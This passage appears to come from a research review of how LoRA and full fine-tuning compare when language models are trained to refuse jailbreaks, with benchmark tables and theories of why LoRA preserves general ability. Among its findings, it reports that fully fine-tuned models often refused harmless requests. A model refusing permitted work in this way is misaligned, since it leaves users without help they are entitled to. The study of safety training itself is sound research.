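All three models kept far more general ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The Llama result is the most convincing, because LoRA stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning did. On Qwen and Mistral, more jailbreaks still worked after LoRA, so an earlier version of the fully fine-tuned model might have offered a similar compromise between general ability and jailbreak resistance.

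The fully fine-tuned models' MMLU scores of 9.34% and 6.25% may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. Guessing would score about 25%, but a reply counts as correct only if it gives the right letter, and Mou and colleagues saw that these models often refused harmless requests. Adding 12,000 general examples to full fine-tuning restored the MMLU scores, but more jailbreaks then worked than after LoRA training on safety data alone.

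LoRA had less effect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. On Qwen, another set of jailbreaks worked 36.6% of the time before training, 15.1% after LoRA and 1.4% after full fine-tuning. LoRA again learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's existing ability. The MATH-500 score was 71.2% before training, 71.6% after LoRA and 66.4% after full fine-tuning.

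### A comparison at similar safety

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on the same jailbreak data, apparently at the same learning rate of 0.00001. The two models ended with similar refusal rates, which makes their other abilities easier to compare.

| Test | Before | Full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, AdvBench | 87% | 98% | 99% |
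| Refusals, DoAnythingNow | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 68.29 | 20.03 | 31.42 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.65 | 35.01 | 45.79 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.79 | 80.97 | 82.56 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.14 | 69.14 | 67.28 |
| MBPP (programming) | 59.20 | 57.40 | 56.80 |

LoRA did about 11 points better than full fine-tuning on BBH and IFEval but still lost more than 35 points on each. It did slightly worse on MMLU and MBPP. LoRA alone is therefore not enough to prevent refusal training from causing large losses in general ability.

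Zhou and colleagues then filtered both updates. They ran harmful requests through the original chat model, found the main directions in each layer's outputs, and added only the part of each update along those directions to the original model. Refusal rates stayed at 92% or higher, while BBH returned to 68.52 for the full update and 68.20 for the LoRA update. IFEval also recovered fully. Both updates thus contained a part that improved refusals with almost no loss in benchmark scores, so the training method mattered less than which part of the update was kept.

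### The orthogonal-subspace account

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by the directions in which it changes the weights. Write V0 for the strongest input directions that singular value decomposition finds in W0, and VΔ for those of the update. If

VΔᵀV0 ≈ 0

the two sets are nearly orthogonal. An input along V0 then passes through W0 as before and gets almost no response from the update. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA actually changed the weights by a larger total amount in most layers, so the size of the update could not explain why it did less damage.

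LoRA's low overlap with W0 may come largely from its random initialisation. The input directions of BA lie in the span of A's rows. Most layers in Llama-3.1-8B take 4,096 inputs, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Even the largest of 10,000 such values would usually be only about 0.06. With the default initialisation and Adam, at Mou and colleagues' learning rate, an entry of A would need about 900 steps in the same direction to move by one standard deviation of its initial distribution. A nearly random A would therefore give a low overlap whatever the adapter learned. The training data also matter, because adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with W0 and reduced the model's ability more.

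Low overlap with the strongest directions also doesn't guarantee that an update is harmless. If a layer's W0 is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1, its strongest input direction is (1, 0), and an adapter with A = (0, 1) has no overlap with it. But if B = (0, −1)ᵀ, then W0 + BA has diagonal entries 3 and 0, and the layer loses its second feature completely. If W0 has full rank, no nonzero update can be orthogonal to all of its input directions.

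Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety has a separate subspace. They took the strongest directions of the weight changes that had made five language models safer and projected later updates onto them. These directions amplified the effects of both useful and harmful training. Removing them from an update trained on mixed data reduced harmfulness and maths ability together. This counts against a separate safety subspace, but it does not rule out that the filter used by Zhou and colleagues works, since that filter took its directions from the model's outputs on harmful requests.

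### When extra rank does damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, offer a different explanation based on rank. They taught refusals to three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Even at rank 1, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning clearly reduced it.

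Their theory uses a single linear layer that already performs an old task and then trains on refusals. The old task's directions contribute only noise to the refusal data. If full fine-tuning runs until the loss can fall no further, it removes all the old weights to eliminate that noise. LoRA first uses its rank to learn refusals and then uses any spare rank to cancel the strongest parts of the old weights. The damage to the old task is at most about

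C × (spare rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old task)

where C is the loss of a layer that always outputs zero. The intrinsic dimension measures how evenly the old task spreads over different directions. With one spare rank, the limit is 83% of C at an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, but less than 1% at 118.5. Complex reasoning would therefore suffer less than a simpler skill.

The prediction for full fine-tuning depends on very long training. If the refusal signal is ten times as large as the noise, gradient descent learns refusals 100 times faster than it removes the old weights. By the time it has closed 99% of the gap to the weights that refusals need, it has removed less than 5% of the old ones. Stopping training at that point would preserve most of the old task without LoRA.

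LoRA did not give a good compromise when Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They suggest this may be because following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues got good results with larger chat models at one-fifth of the learning rate, so model size or learning rate could also explain this result.

### Could learning rates explain the results?

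LoRA is usually trained at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Mou and colleagues set it ten times higher. A higher rate normally causes more forgetting, so it does not explain why LoRA preserved more ability in their experiments. It may have helped LoRA learn refusals, since they found that LoRA often learned slowly at low rates.

Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning can exaggerate LoRA's advantage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both, 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning tends to cause catastrophic forgetting when the rate is too high. Some of the reasoning loss, and some of the smaller gap that Zhou and colleagues found, may therefore come from the learning rate.

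When the fine-tuning data is harmless, LoRA's usual learning rates could make it look worse than full fine-tuning at preserving refusals. A LoRA model trained at ten times the full fine-tuning rate might lose more refusals, even if LoRA would have protected them at a lower rate. But if both methods used the low rate, LoRA might keep its refusals only because it had barely learned the new task. To separate these effects, a study would need to test each method at several learning rates and compare refusals at equal accuracy on the new task.
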